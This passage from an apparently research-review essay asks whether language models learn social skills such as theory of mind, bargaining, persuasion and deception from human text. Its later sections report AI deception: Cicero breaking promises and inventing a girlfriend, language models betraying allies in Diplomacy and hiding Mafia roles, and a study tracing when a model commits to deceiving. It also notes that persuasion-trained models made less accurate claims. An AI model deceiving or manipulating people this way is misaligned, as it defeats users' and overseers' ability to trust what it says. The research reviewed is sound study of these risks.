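The good dialogues had features such as gradual concessions and reasons tied to the item, while the poor ones had abrupt price changes or broke off early. The difference between them suggests that the quality of the bargaining in the transcripts matters. The success of GPT-5's dialogues is harder to interpret, because we can't tell from them where GPT-5 learned to bargain. But their success shows that the method can work without transcripts of real people, at least when the sellers are simulated.

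Strategies from the charity conversations also worked surprisingly well for bargaining, with 44% of conversations ending in a deal. This suggests that much of the benefit came from general advice about keeping a conversation moving. Such advice would especially help an old model given few instructions, and a newer model might gain much less.

### Labels for skill and success

All three systems whose sources are known had information that plain text usually lacks. In the tutoring prompt, the researchers marked which reply came from a novice and which from an expert. The support assistant's training data included outcomes and flags for top performers. Yang and colleagues had the final result of each conversation and a model's assessment of how well each message worked.

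Labels like these matter because, as in the chess experiments, a network that imitates everyone reproduces average behaviour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention, for example, that top support agents often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis. Suppose top agents handle 5% of chats and open with a diagnostic question 80% of the time, while other agents do so 30% of the time. A network that can't tell who is writing should give such a question a probability of

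$$0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.3=0.325$$

and will usually write something else. If a label identifies the writer as a top agent, the probability rises to 0.8. Both predictions are accurate, and the text contains the experts' habit in both cases. Without the label, though, nothing tells the network that the rarer behaviour is the better one.

Skill labels can also help a model interpret transcripts. When GPT-4o saw a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake, it could compare the two. An unlabelled archive seldom contains two replies to the same message, and even when it does, a reader has to work out which is better. The tutoring researchers could measure how much the labels helped by repeating their experiment with the labels removed or randomly swapped. If the guidance were just as good, that would mean GPT-4o could already recognise good tutoring.

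Outcome labels can mislead because people often use a phrase when things are already going well. Suppose half of all support chats are easy and agents solve 95% of them, while they solve 65% of the hard ones. Agents use a cheerful phrase in 60% of easy chats and 30% of hard ones, and the phrase has no effect. Agents would still solve 85% of the chats that contain the phrase and only 76% of the others, so a model trained on these outcomes would recommend the phrase. Grouping similar points in a conversation, as Yang and colleagues do, reduces this problem but can't remove differences that don't appear in the text, such as how badly a seller needs the money. A company could test whether a phrase works by having its assistant suggest it in randomly chosen chats.

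The choice of outcome also affects what a system learns. One trained on completed deals may concede too much, and one trained on short chats may rush customers. Skill labels based on such measures have the same weakness. The software company judged its agents by speed, resolution rate and customer ratings, so an agent who patiently calmed an angry customer might not have counted as a top performer.

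Labelled outcomes aren't always necessary. In judgemental bootstrapping, equations fitted to experts' decisions, without any record of the outcomes, did about as well as the experts. But the researchers had chosen those people for their expertise, and that selection is itself a kind of label. An employer uses the same kind of label when it trains a model only on its best negotiators' emails.

Ordinary text contains some weak labels. Forum readers vote on replies, a customer writes "thanks, that worked", and an email signature gives a job title. A next-token predictor can learn how these signs relate to what people write, but they often come after the conduct they label. The customer's thanks, for example, follow the advice, so they can't help a network predict it. Developers could avoid this by putting the outcome at the top of each transcript, much as Andreas proposed labelling a few documents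 with the author's goals. They could then have the trained model continue a conversation marked as a success.

Expert skill is easiest to draw out of transcripts where an employer already counts results, such as sales or solved problems. Hardly anyone records who is good at declining invitations or settling family arguments, and people would disagree about how to score these skills. For example, a refusal that leaves the host feeling appreciated may lead to another invitation the following week, which is a success only if the guest wanted one.

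## From recognising a social situation to acting well in it

In the tutoring and bargaining studies, researchers gave the model guidance just before it replied. In an ordinary conversation, a model gets no such guidance and has to work out for itself what the other person believes or wants, then use that in its reply. The fourth premise, that a model can use what it has learned when it acts, depends on whether it can do this.

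Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to other people. Its explicit form is saying what another person believes, and its applied form is using that belief to predict or choose behaviour. Language models have done well on explicit tests for some time. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a test from November 2023 in which GPT-4 was given stories about social blunders. In one, Sarah spills coffee on a dress and tells her friend Helen that she was going to wear it to Helen's surprise party. GPT-4 explained such blunders almost as accurately as people do, although it hedged up to 42% of its answers. Holl-Etten and colleagues call this applied theory of mind, but explaining someone else's blunder doesn't show that GPT-4 would avoid making one itself.

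### One story and three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, separated the two abilities with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
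- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will therefore pay for the can, and it is reasonable for her to do so. The question about what Mary knows tests explicit theory of mind, and the questions about what she will do and whether it is reasonable test applied theory of mind. Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged sound. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which is a useful precaution because the word "thinks" alone affected models' answers in the false-belief tests.

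Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the larger models:

| Model | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
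| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Many of the scores in the last column are far below the 50% expected from guessing, because these models mostly answered as if Mary knew about the mould. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it wrote several paragraphs about the danger of the snake, left out that the neighbour couldn't know about it, and gave the same answer. This instruction raised GPT-4o's score for predicting behaviour to 62.8% but slightly lowered Llama 405B's.

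The question of whether Mary's conduct was reasonable is less clear than the others, since someone might read it as asking whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. But people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. Post-training may also contribute. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training could explain why models predicted behaviour unusually well in stories about healthcare products. In other stories, the same sensitivity to danger might make a model more likely to choose the answer in which somebody reports the problem.

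### Missing capacity or unused competence

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) used the same stories in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* to investigate why models fail. Their clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B, a small post-trained model, which identified what the character knew in 99.4% of the stories but predicted her behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%.

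Saxena and colleagues consider two hypotheses. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or it may have the relevant social knowledge but not reliably apply it when prompted in the ordinary way. Developers would address the first problem by improving the model's reasoning and the second by finding a better way to draw out that knowledge.

The reminder gave Llama almost no information that it couldn't already state, so the improvement suggests that Llama had the competence but wasn't using it. Reminders also helped larger models in Gu and colleagues' tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. Llama 405B's score rose from 58.2% to 89.5% on prediction, but only from 10.0% to 25.8% on judgement.

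But a reminder also points the model to the fact that matters, and part of the skill is noticing that fact without help, as a good negotiator notices what the other side doesn't know. Saxena and colleagues also point out that improvement with help doesn't prove the model already had all the necessary knowledge.

Other kinds of help had mixed effects. Showing Llama 8B an answered question from the same family of scenarios raised its score for predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. This suggests that the example did not teach the model to keep track of what people know, which should have raised both scores.

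The best evidence for a missing capacity comes from DynToM, a test in which people's mental states change over several scenes. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct mental states, so the models only had to reason about how those states were related. Even then, Llama 8B answered 22.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5 7B 42.2%, with seven or eight options per question. Real negotiations are more like DynToM than like the story about Mary, because each side's beliefs change with every message. But Saxena and colleagues tested no model with more than 20 billion parameters, and leave open whether larger models have the same difficulty.

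A few extra steps of next-token training on related stories just before each question made almost no difference. Training instead on the correct answers to questions about those stories helped more, raising Llama 8B from 41.4% to 54.4% on a test of nested beliefs, such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks. A few steps on at most four examples are hardly comparable to training on trillions of tokens, so these results are only weak evidence that next-token training is a poor way to teach applied theory of mind.

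The exact scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Gu and colleagues report 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for Llama 3.1 8B on the three questions, while Saxena and colleagues report 99.4%, 28.9% and 26.2%. Both sets of results show the gap between knowing and applying, but they differ by 28 points on the last question, so single figures deserve little weight.

### Newer models

GPT-5 can predict how someone with a false belief will act, at least in a familiar kind of puzzle. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave it a false-belief test based on a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom, in which an object is moved without a character seeing it. People who know where the object is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there. GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave a probability of about 100% to the container where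 the character believed the object was. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent.

Yet GPT-5 predicted behaviour correctly in only 64.4% of the SimpleToM stories. One explanation is that stories about moved objects are so well known that GPT-5 recognises what kind of reasoning they require, whereas a story about buying crisps gives no such cue. If so, GPT-5 can use a character's belief to predict behaviour but often fails to notice that it should. Alternatively, it may have learned the answers to the moved-object stories without acquiring a general ability.

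*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) replaced invented stories with real counselling sessions, emotional support chats and the charity conversations from which Yang and colleagues drew persuasive strategies. In one task, models read a passage and chose the best of four descriptions of a speaker's mental state. In the other, they saw only a profile of the speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, and chose which of four continuations followed from it.

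GPT-5 chose the right description in 93% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of conversation, but the right continuation in only 15% to 17%. Most of the other 13 models did about as badly on continuations. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which chose the right one in 80% to 87% of cases. A professional counsellor got all 20 items right in a sample of the counselling items. Gemini and one of the researchers, an expert in analysing dialogue, each got 80% of the same items right.

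The low scores need careful interpretation. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so something must have drawn GPT-5 towards the wrong continuations. GPT-4o wrote these to resemble the right one and also produced the mental-state profiles, so a wrong option may sometimes have matched the profile's wording more closely than what the person actually said next. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the wrong options with unrelated passages, GPT-5 scored 95% on counselling, 92% on emotional support and 62% on persuasion. The comparison with people is also weak. Ordinary people who tried the easier task of describing mental states scored only 24% to 32%, close to guessing, which suggests they weren't paying much attention.

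Still, Gemini's success shows that a language model can make this kind of inference. It doesn't show where the ability came from, since Gemini is a post-trained model. Gemini could also reason before answering, so its success isn't evidence that it could make the inference in a single forward pass.

Yadav and colleagues masked references to the answer letters in Gemini's reasoning and gave it to a much weaker model, Mistral 24B. Mistral's score on the counselling items rose from 6% to 60% with Gemini's reasoning, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. However, Gemini's reasoning still ruled out wrong options one by one, so Mistral may have done little more than choose the answer that the reasoning implied.

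### Checking what the other person means

Holding a conversation takes more than choosing among four options. In conversation, people keep checking that they have understood one another, which linguists call grounding. They ask what someone meant, ask for more detail, or say "I see".

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often models do this. They took 100 typed conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, English lessons and the same charity conversations. At each turn taken by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own reply. The model and the person were therefore always responding to the same history. These are the percentages of messages in which the people and GPT-3.5 did each kind of checking:

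| Conversations | Asked for more detail (people / GPT-3.5) | Only acknowledged (people / GPT-3.5) | Asked what was meant (people / GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Charity appeals | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. For example, when someone seeking support said that her friends at work were upset about her leaving for a new job, the human supporter asked whether she was happy about the new position. GPT-3.5 replied that it understood why she felt down and began to reassure her.

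Part of the gap arises because Shaikh and colleagues counted an acknowledgement only if the message did nothing else. Assistants generally write long replies, and a long reply that began with "I understand" didn't qualify. But this way of counting doesn't explain why the model almost never asked what somebody meant.

Post-training seems to be a large part of the cause. In the emotional support chats, a version of GPT-3.5 trained to follow instructions asked for more detail in 29% of its messages, about as often as people did. The chat version did so in only 11%. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences makes models check their understanding less often, but their evidence from a Mistral model is mixed. After this training, the share of the model's messages that asked for more detail fell from 20% to 16%, but the share with acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%.

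Changing the prompt was enough to make the chat version of GPT-3.5 ask for more detail in 42% of its messages, far more often than people did. Its agreement with people about when to ask rose from 0.12 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement, but was still low. The model could evidently ask questions, but it had more trouble choosing when to ask them. Models also had trouble with timing when they had to say directly when a listener could speak.

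These models are old, and the other person in the recorded conversations never reacted to what the models wrote. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) uses logs of live conversations between people and language models. The people were three times as likely as the models to clarify something and 16 times as likely to make a follow-up request.

This difference is striking, but the user and the assistant have different jobs. The user has a goal, so they follow up when the first answer falls short. A fairer comparison would give human assistants the same users and tasks as the model. If they asked far more questions than the model and served the users better, the model would be failing at something people do well.

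### Writing the next line

In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge what models would say in social situations. Their benchmark has 5,702 invented scenes. In one, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet at a café. Alex has just raised money for his company, while Jamie's department is being reorganised. Jamie says he has worked three weekends in a row and was answering emails at 2 a.m. The model has to write Alex's reply. Alex could sound condescending if he sympathises, or boastful if he jokes about his own workload.

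The models also wrote what they thought each character felt, wanted or believed. At least three trained annotators compared two anonymous responses to the same scene, judging both the analysis and the reply. They could prefer either one, call both good or call both poor. The researchers spent $132,400 on annotators and collected 17,676 votes on 15 models. They then ranked the models with the Elo system used in chess, which rates players by their results against each other.

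GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 ranked highest, with similar ratings, and three smaller models ranked lowest. Some models with similar scores on coding or science tests ranked far apart. Rankings also varied by type of scene, so a model that handled friendships well did not necessarily handle family disputes well. This suggests that the benchmark measures several narrower abilities rather than one general social skill.

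Wang and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at acting than at understanding. Their main evidence is that six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' comments concerned behaviour, such as resolving the problem or calming a conflict, and that the comments on these themes were mostly negative. But 60 of their 100 themes concerned behaviour, so one would expect six in the top ten even if these themes drew no more comments on average than the others. Comments about the models' reasoning about mental states were also mostly negative, so the evidence for the difference is weak.

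As a test of conduct, the benchmark also doesn't show whether a model can recover from a bad start, because each model wrote only one reply per scene. It included no replies written by people, and Elo ratings only compare the models with each other, so the best model might be better or worse than an ordinary person at talking to Jamie.

On a sample of 152 comparisons, a human annotator working alone agreed with a panel of experts 84% of the time, while four recent language models did so only 43% to 45% of the time. Other studies that use one model to judge another's social conduct therefore need to check those judgements against people's, as the tutoring researchers did on a small scale.

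### Bargaining toward a goal

In negotiations, the effect of a bad decision can be measured. *Deal or No Deal?*, an early experiment by Lewis and colleagues from 2017, shows why imitation alone can lead to bad decisions. The researchers collected about 5,800 typed dialogues in which pairs of people divided up books, hats and balls that each person valued differently. A network trained only to imitate these dialogues wrote fluently but compromised too readily. After further training that rewarded it for the value of the items it ended up with, the network held out longer for a better deal, but people also walked away from it more often.

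A year later, He and colleagues found much the same with the Craigslist dialogues, again using a very small network. Training a network only to imitate people gives it no push to concede less than they do. It might have learned very little about bargaining, or it might have learned a good deal without using it to pursue a goal, and we can't tell which from the final prices. Even Yang and colleagues' more recent system reached more deals but at worse prices.

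*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests newer models in a much harsher kind of bargaining, simulated nuclear crises in which Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini played against one another. Each turn, the models forecast their opponent's action on an escalation scale where strategic nuclear war scores 1,000. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models based these forecasts on their opponents' records, and Claude exploited the patterns it found.

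The models could therefore apply an assessment of an opponent over many turns, at least when the game required them to make a forecast before moving, which works much like the reminder in the story about Mary. The forecasts were sometimes badly wrong at the most important moments, and GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression. In one game it chose strategic nuclear war while describing its move as "controlled" and "limited". The average errors are also hard to interpret without comparing them with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. Every player was a model, so the results may not apply to human opponents.

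### Persuading people

The strongest evidence that language models can influence people, as well as understand social situations, comes from research on persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

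It is much less clear that the systems had learned to persuade from records of people persuading one another. A model can produce relevant facts on almost any subject in seconds, which no canvasser can do. That could be enough to win an argument even with little understanding of the other person.

Earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that facts account for much of the persuasive effect in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of information. Telling models to use techniques that rely more on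 reading the other person, such as appealing to their moral values or drawing out their experiences, worked less well than a basic prompt. The more persuasive models also tended to make less accurate claims.

These results are evidence against the idea that models persuade mainly through tacit skill absorbed in next-token training. If a model had learned from millions of arguments how to adjust to the person it is talking to, we would expect larger models and tailored arguments to have made more difference. But next-token training also supplied most of the facts and the fluent prose, and further training can only build on abilities the model already has or can learn quickly. A political chat with a stranger also gives the model little time to learn what matters to that person.

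Raising money may depend less on facts, since most people already know that charities need donations. To find out what the AI systems did differently from the canvassers, researchers could give canvassers an assistant that supplies facts during the conversation, or restrict the AI to the facts the canvassers used. If the AI still had an advantage, it would have to come from something other than facts, such as patience, consistency or a better choice of what to say next. Researchers could then compare the system with an earlier version that had not been trained to persuade, to see how much of the remaining advantage came from the later rewards.

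### Which failures count against learning

A failure shows that a model has not learned a skill only if reasonable attempts to elicit the skill also fail. By this standard, the poor predictions about Mary mainly reflect a failure to use a learned skill, because a reminder corrected most of them in several models. The shortage of questions in GPT-3.5's replies is the same kind of failure, since a different prompt produced more than enough. Neither failure is good evidence that conduct can't be learned from text, although both would matter to anyone relying on the model.

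Failures that remain after help are a more serious problem for the third premise. Small models reasoned poorly about changing beliefs even when given the correct beliefs, and GPT-3.5 still asked its questions at different moments than people did. Both failures could be signs that training on text hadn't taught the models something people know. They could also disappear in larger models, as the failure to forecast conversations did in Gemini 3 Pro.

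Bargaining models trained by imitation concede too much, and this failure falls between the two. Training towards a goal changed the behaviour, but such training can teach new skills as well as draw out old ones. For the same reason, a persuasive post-trained system shows that a model can use social skill, or a good substitute for it, but not that the skill came from human traces.

Testing base models would help settle some of these cases, as it did for forecasts of people's choices in repeated games. Researchers could give a base model the story about Mary with no question attached and compare the probabilities of a next sentence in which she pays and one in which she reports the mould. If base models usually gave a higher probability to her paying, while their post-trained versions gave a higher probability to her reporting it, next-token training would have taught the models the connection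 between belief and action, and post-training would have made it harder for them to use.

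## Deception and concealment in written records

Deception is the hardest social skill to learn from records, because the better someone hides something, the more their writing resembles honest writing. If bluffing sellers wrote exactly as firm ones do, nobody could tell from the messages which sellers were bluffing.

Known lies are also a biased sample, since somebody usually had to detect them. Suppose members of a forum tell 80 skilful lies and 20 clumsy ones, and readers expose 5% of the skilful lies and half of the clumsy ones. Of the 14 exposed lies, 10 are clumsy, although clumsy lies are only a fifth of the total. The other 86 lies look like true statements. A model trained on the forum would associate lying mainly with clumsy writing. Punishing a model for the lies its judges detect would have a similar bias, because the best lies would go unpunished.

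However, a model doesn't need examples of successful lies to learn how to word one. If the best lies read like honest messages, it can imitate honest messages, which are plentiful. Honest messages help much less with learning when to lie. It is therefore useful to separate three things a predictor might learn: how lies differ in wording from honest messages, when people lie, and how they keep a false account consistent over time.

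### How rarely researchers know the truth

In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports on detecting lies from their wording. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could check, such as descriptions of an object. In another 38%, researchers told people to lie or be truthful but couldn't verify what each person said. In 26%, researchers inferred which statements were lies, for example from court decisions or readers' impressions.

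Automated methods for detecting lies in text were 74.4% accurate on average, where guessing would give 50%. After adjustment for other differences between studies, large language models scored 79% and simple statistical methods 80%. Accuracy was about five percentage points lower when researchers tested a method on a different dataset from the one it had learned from, so part of what these methods learn is probably specific to one dataset. The studies most often used fake reviews, which differ from conversation because nobody answers them.

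Results can be hard to interpret when the labels marking statements as true or false are inferred. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes a study in which accuracy was slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% for real trials. If the trial labels came from the courts' decisions, the method may have learned what courts find unconvincing rather than what is false.

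Even 74% accuracy is not much use when lies are rare. If 5% of messages are lies, and a detector correctly classifies 74% of lies and 74% of honest messages, only about 13% of the messages it flags will be lies. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), laypeople detect lies no better than chance. People usually assume that others are telling the truth, which is sensible in ordinary life, where most statements are honest.

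### Betrayal in Diplomacy

Some board games give researchers a better record of the truth. In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers just before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. The game has no dice, and a player often needs another's support to win a battle, so a lot depends on unenforceable promises.

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 249 online games with 145,000 messages. They identified friendships from players' orders to support each other's armies, and betrayals from the attacks that ended some of these friendships. They matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar stage of a game. They analyzed only messages sent before the last friendly act, while the victim was still cooperating. In one exchange, Austria answers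 Germany's proposal with "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through", and then invades.

A simple statistical model told seasons of friendships that later ended in betrayal from seasons of lasting ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% by chance. Betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, and used fewer words about future plans than their victims did. A second model, built to pick out the last season before a betrayal, also did slightly better than chance. As the betrayal approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite.

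Niculae and colleagues say their model did better than the players, who had failed to see the betrayal coming. But the victims performed at chance because the dataset includes only those who were still cooperating, and leaves out anyone who became suspicious and attacked first. As Niculae and colleagues point out, if the signs had been obvious, the victim would have acted on them and there would have been no betrayal. The dataset therefore over-represents successful lies, unlike the forum example, which over-represents failed ones.

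The signs may also not indicate concealment. A player might stop making plans because an alliance has become less useful, and decide to attack only later. Niculae and colleagues suggest that a partner's constant planning can itself strain the relationship. The model may therefore have detected failing friendships more than hidden intentions.

### Lies that the liars marked

In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues had Diplomacy players mark whether each message they sent was truthful or a lie, and whether they believed each message they received. The labels therefore include lies that nobody discovered. Across twelve games, players marked 842 of their 17,289 messages as lies.

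*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted these lies by type. It put 459 in a catch-all category and counted 286 about moves, 28 that feigned trust or loyalty, 27 false excuses and only 24 that withheld information. Players probably withheld information much more often than that, because a player who hides a plan by not mentioning it has no message to mark. The dataset is therefore a much better record of lying than of concealment, and the television buyer's $192 target would not have appeared in it as a lie either.

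Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, compared how well language models and the recipients detected lies in 915 messages from one game. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that were lies with the share of lies found, and has a maximum of 1.

| Who or what judged the messages | F1 score for lies |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.093 |
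| GPT-4 | about 0.22 |
| Players who received the messages | 0.247 |
| GPT-4, revising GPT-3's answers after feedback from GPT-4 | about 0.30 |
| Small network trained on labelled lies | 0.318 |

The models and the players both did badly, although better than chance. The comparison may have favoured the models, because Banerjee and colleagues say their prompts drew on information about players' orders. If these were the orders for the same turn, the prompts would have included evidence of which promises the sender broke, which the recipient didn't have when judging the message.

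Later work hasn't clearly improved on this. In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) claim a new best average F1 score of 0.60 across lies and honest messages. The small network in the table averaged 0.607, though on different messages.

Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), in *Looking Into The Past*, tested how well Gemini 2.0 Flash could tell lies from honest messages, using 2,384 messages from human games of Avalon, in which players have secret roles and both sides have reasons to lie. Adding the earlier conversation raised the model's accuracy from 38% to 70%, but calling every message true would have been right 82% of the time. When lies and honest messages were weighted equally, its accuracy was about 52% with or without the conversation, compared with 50% for guessing. Clay and colleagues admit that they struggled to label the messages correctly themselves. Gemini 2.0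 Flash is well behind the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

### What Cicero learned from people

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a system that played Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. A planner trained by reinforcement learning chose its moves, and a language model trained on messages from human games wrote messages to fit those moves. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. News reports credited it with skill at negotiation and trickery.

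Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much the messages contributed to Cicero's success. They ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could communicate. Depending on the game, these three could use ordinary English, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old games. The most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, the territories that players need to win, compared with random messages. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect may be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Against copies of itself, Cicero's success therefore came almost entirely from the planner.

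Cicero won 20 of 24 games that included people. To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded the moves each player intended before negotiating and compared them with the final orders. People adopted 10.9% of the new moves that Cicero suggested and 21.1% of those that other people suggested. The players knew that a machine was taking part and became fairly good at identifying it, so they may have distrusted machines in general rather than judged what Cicero wrote. Even so, these results do not support the idea that Cicero won by learning to persuade from human messages.

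Researchers disagree about how deceptive Cicero was. In the same games, 0.76% of its messages to people contained promises about moves that it then broke, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. Yet people suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, and only 7.1% of one another's. *AI Deception* (2023) judges Cicero more harshly based on individual cases, reporting that it made a commitment it never intended to keep, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and lied about a girlfriend to explain a ten-minute outage.

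Both accounts could be right. The broken-promise rates cover only promises about particular moves, so they miss false alliances and invented girlfriends. They are also rough, because only about half of the broken promises that the automatic method flagged were real.

Ordinary language models can now play Diplomacy without a separate planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) used one language model to list the promises a player made and another to check whether the player's next orders kept them, and found that models differed in how often they betrayed others. Cicero's builders knew which part of it had learned from human messages, but with general-purpose models it is much harder to tell whether such behaviour comes from human text or from post-training.

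### Wording, timing and consistency

There is some evidence that lies are worded differently from truthful messages, but it is weak, at least for lies told to someone on guard against them. In the games with Cicero, people caught only 5 of the 45 lies that other people told them. They suspected about 7% of these messages, so marking messages at random at that rate would have caught about three. A next-token predictor would gain little from learning such faint differences, but it would also need to change little about how it writes truthful messages to write a convincing lie.

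There is better evidence that people lie in predictable circumstances. In their 2025 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues built a lie detector that considers what each player stands to gain, using estimates from Cicero's planner. Suppose player $j$ asks player $i$ to make a move $\hat a_i$ and promises to make a move $\hat a_j$ in return, while $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the moves they might otherwise make. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the players' expected future rewards, the detector calculates

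$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bait}&=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)\\
\text{switch}&=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)\\
\text{edge}&=u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j)
\end{aligned}$$

For example, a buyer might promise to pay $225 for the television on Saturday if the seller turns other buyers away. The bait is what the seller gains by agreeing if the buyer keeps his promise. The switch is how much worse off the seller is if the buyer never comes. The edge is what the buyer gains from having the set reserved while he looks for a cheaper one.

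The detector combined these three values with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages collected by Peskov and colleagues, 80 of them lies, it flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. Llama 3.1 8B, which received the board position and Cicero's forecast of the sender's moves, flagged nearly half of all messages. Of those, 9.5% were lies, barely more than the 8% expected from flagging at random.

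The detector still missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no definite proposal to evaluate. The result may also overstate its performance, because the training and test messages came from the same dataset and some may have belonged to the same conversations. On games from another collection, human reviewers judged 73% of the messages it flagged to be deceptive.

This is good evidence that someone who understands the stakes can predict some lies. But the detector got its knowledge of the stakes from a planner trained to play Diplomacy, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn this from messages. A next-token predictor could learn some of it if the record also included the players' orders. To predict the orders accurately, it would have to learn when players break their promises, even if nobody had labelled the lies. Most emails and forum threads don't come with a comparable record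 of what people did, so a broken promise often doesn't show up in them.

How often people lie also depends on the listener. In the games with Cicero, players marked about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2.0% of those to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero would not hold a grudge. A model could learn this pattern only from records that show both who the listener was and which messages were false.

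The evidence is thinnest on keeping a false account consistent. A liar has to keep track of what is true, what they have told each person and what each person could find out. Honest writing and fiction can teach part of this, because predicting any long account requires remembering what the author has already said, whether or not it is true. They are less useful for learning to maintain different stories for different listeners, which requires applied theory of mind, a skill many models use unreliably.

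*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from Mafia, a game in which a few players must hide their role from the others. A language model trying to identify the mafia from transcripts did worse when the players were language models than when they were people, although it beat chance in both cases. This suggests that models can maintain a false role at least as well as people. But the mafia may also be harder to identify among language models because the models write so much alike, even if their stories are no more consistent than people's.

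In a more direct test, researchers could give a model a cover story and have several people question it, each knowing a different part of the truth. They would count how often the model contradicted itself or said something its questioner knew to be false, and compare this with how often it made mistakes when telling the truth about equally complicated events.

### Deception without written reasoning

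The connection with scheming depends on whether a model can deceive within a forward pass. Base models can forecast people's choices in a single pass, so some social prediction doesn't require written reasoning. Choosing to deceive someone is a further step, and much of the research on it concerns models that write out their reasoning. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) defines strategic deception partly by reasoning steps that explicitly justify it. This definition is reasonable for studying written plans, but it excludes deception without one.

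Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the sentence at which a model commits to deceiving. They used five settings, including used-car sales and negotiation, in which deception could be advantageous but no prompt asked for it. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, had the model continue from there many times, and measured how often the result was deceptive. If the share of deceptive results jumped from 10% to 90% after one sentence, for example, that sentence would be the point of commitment.

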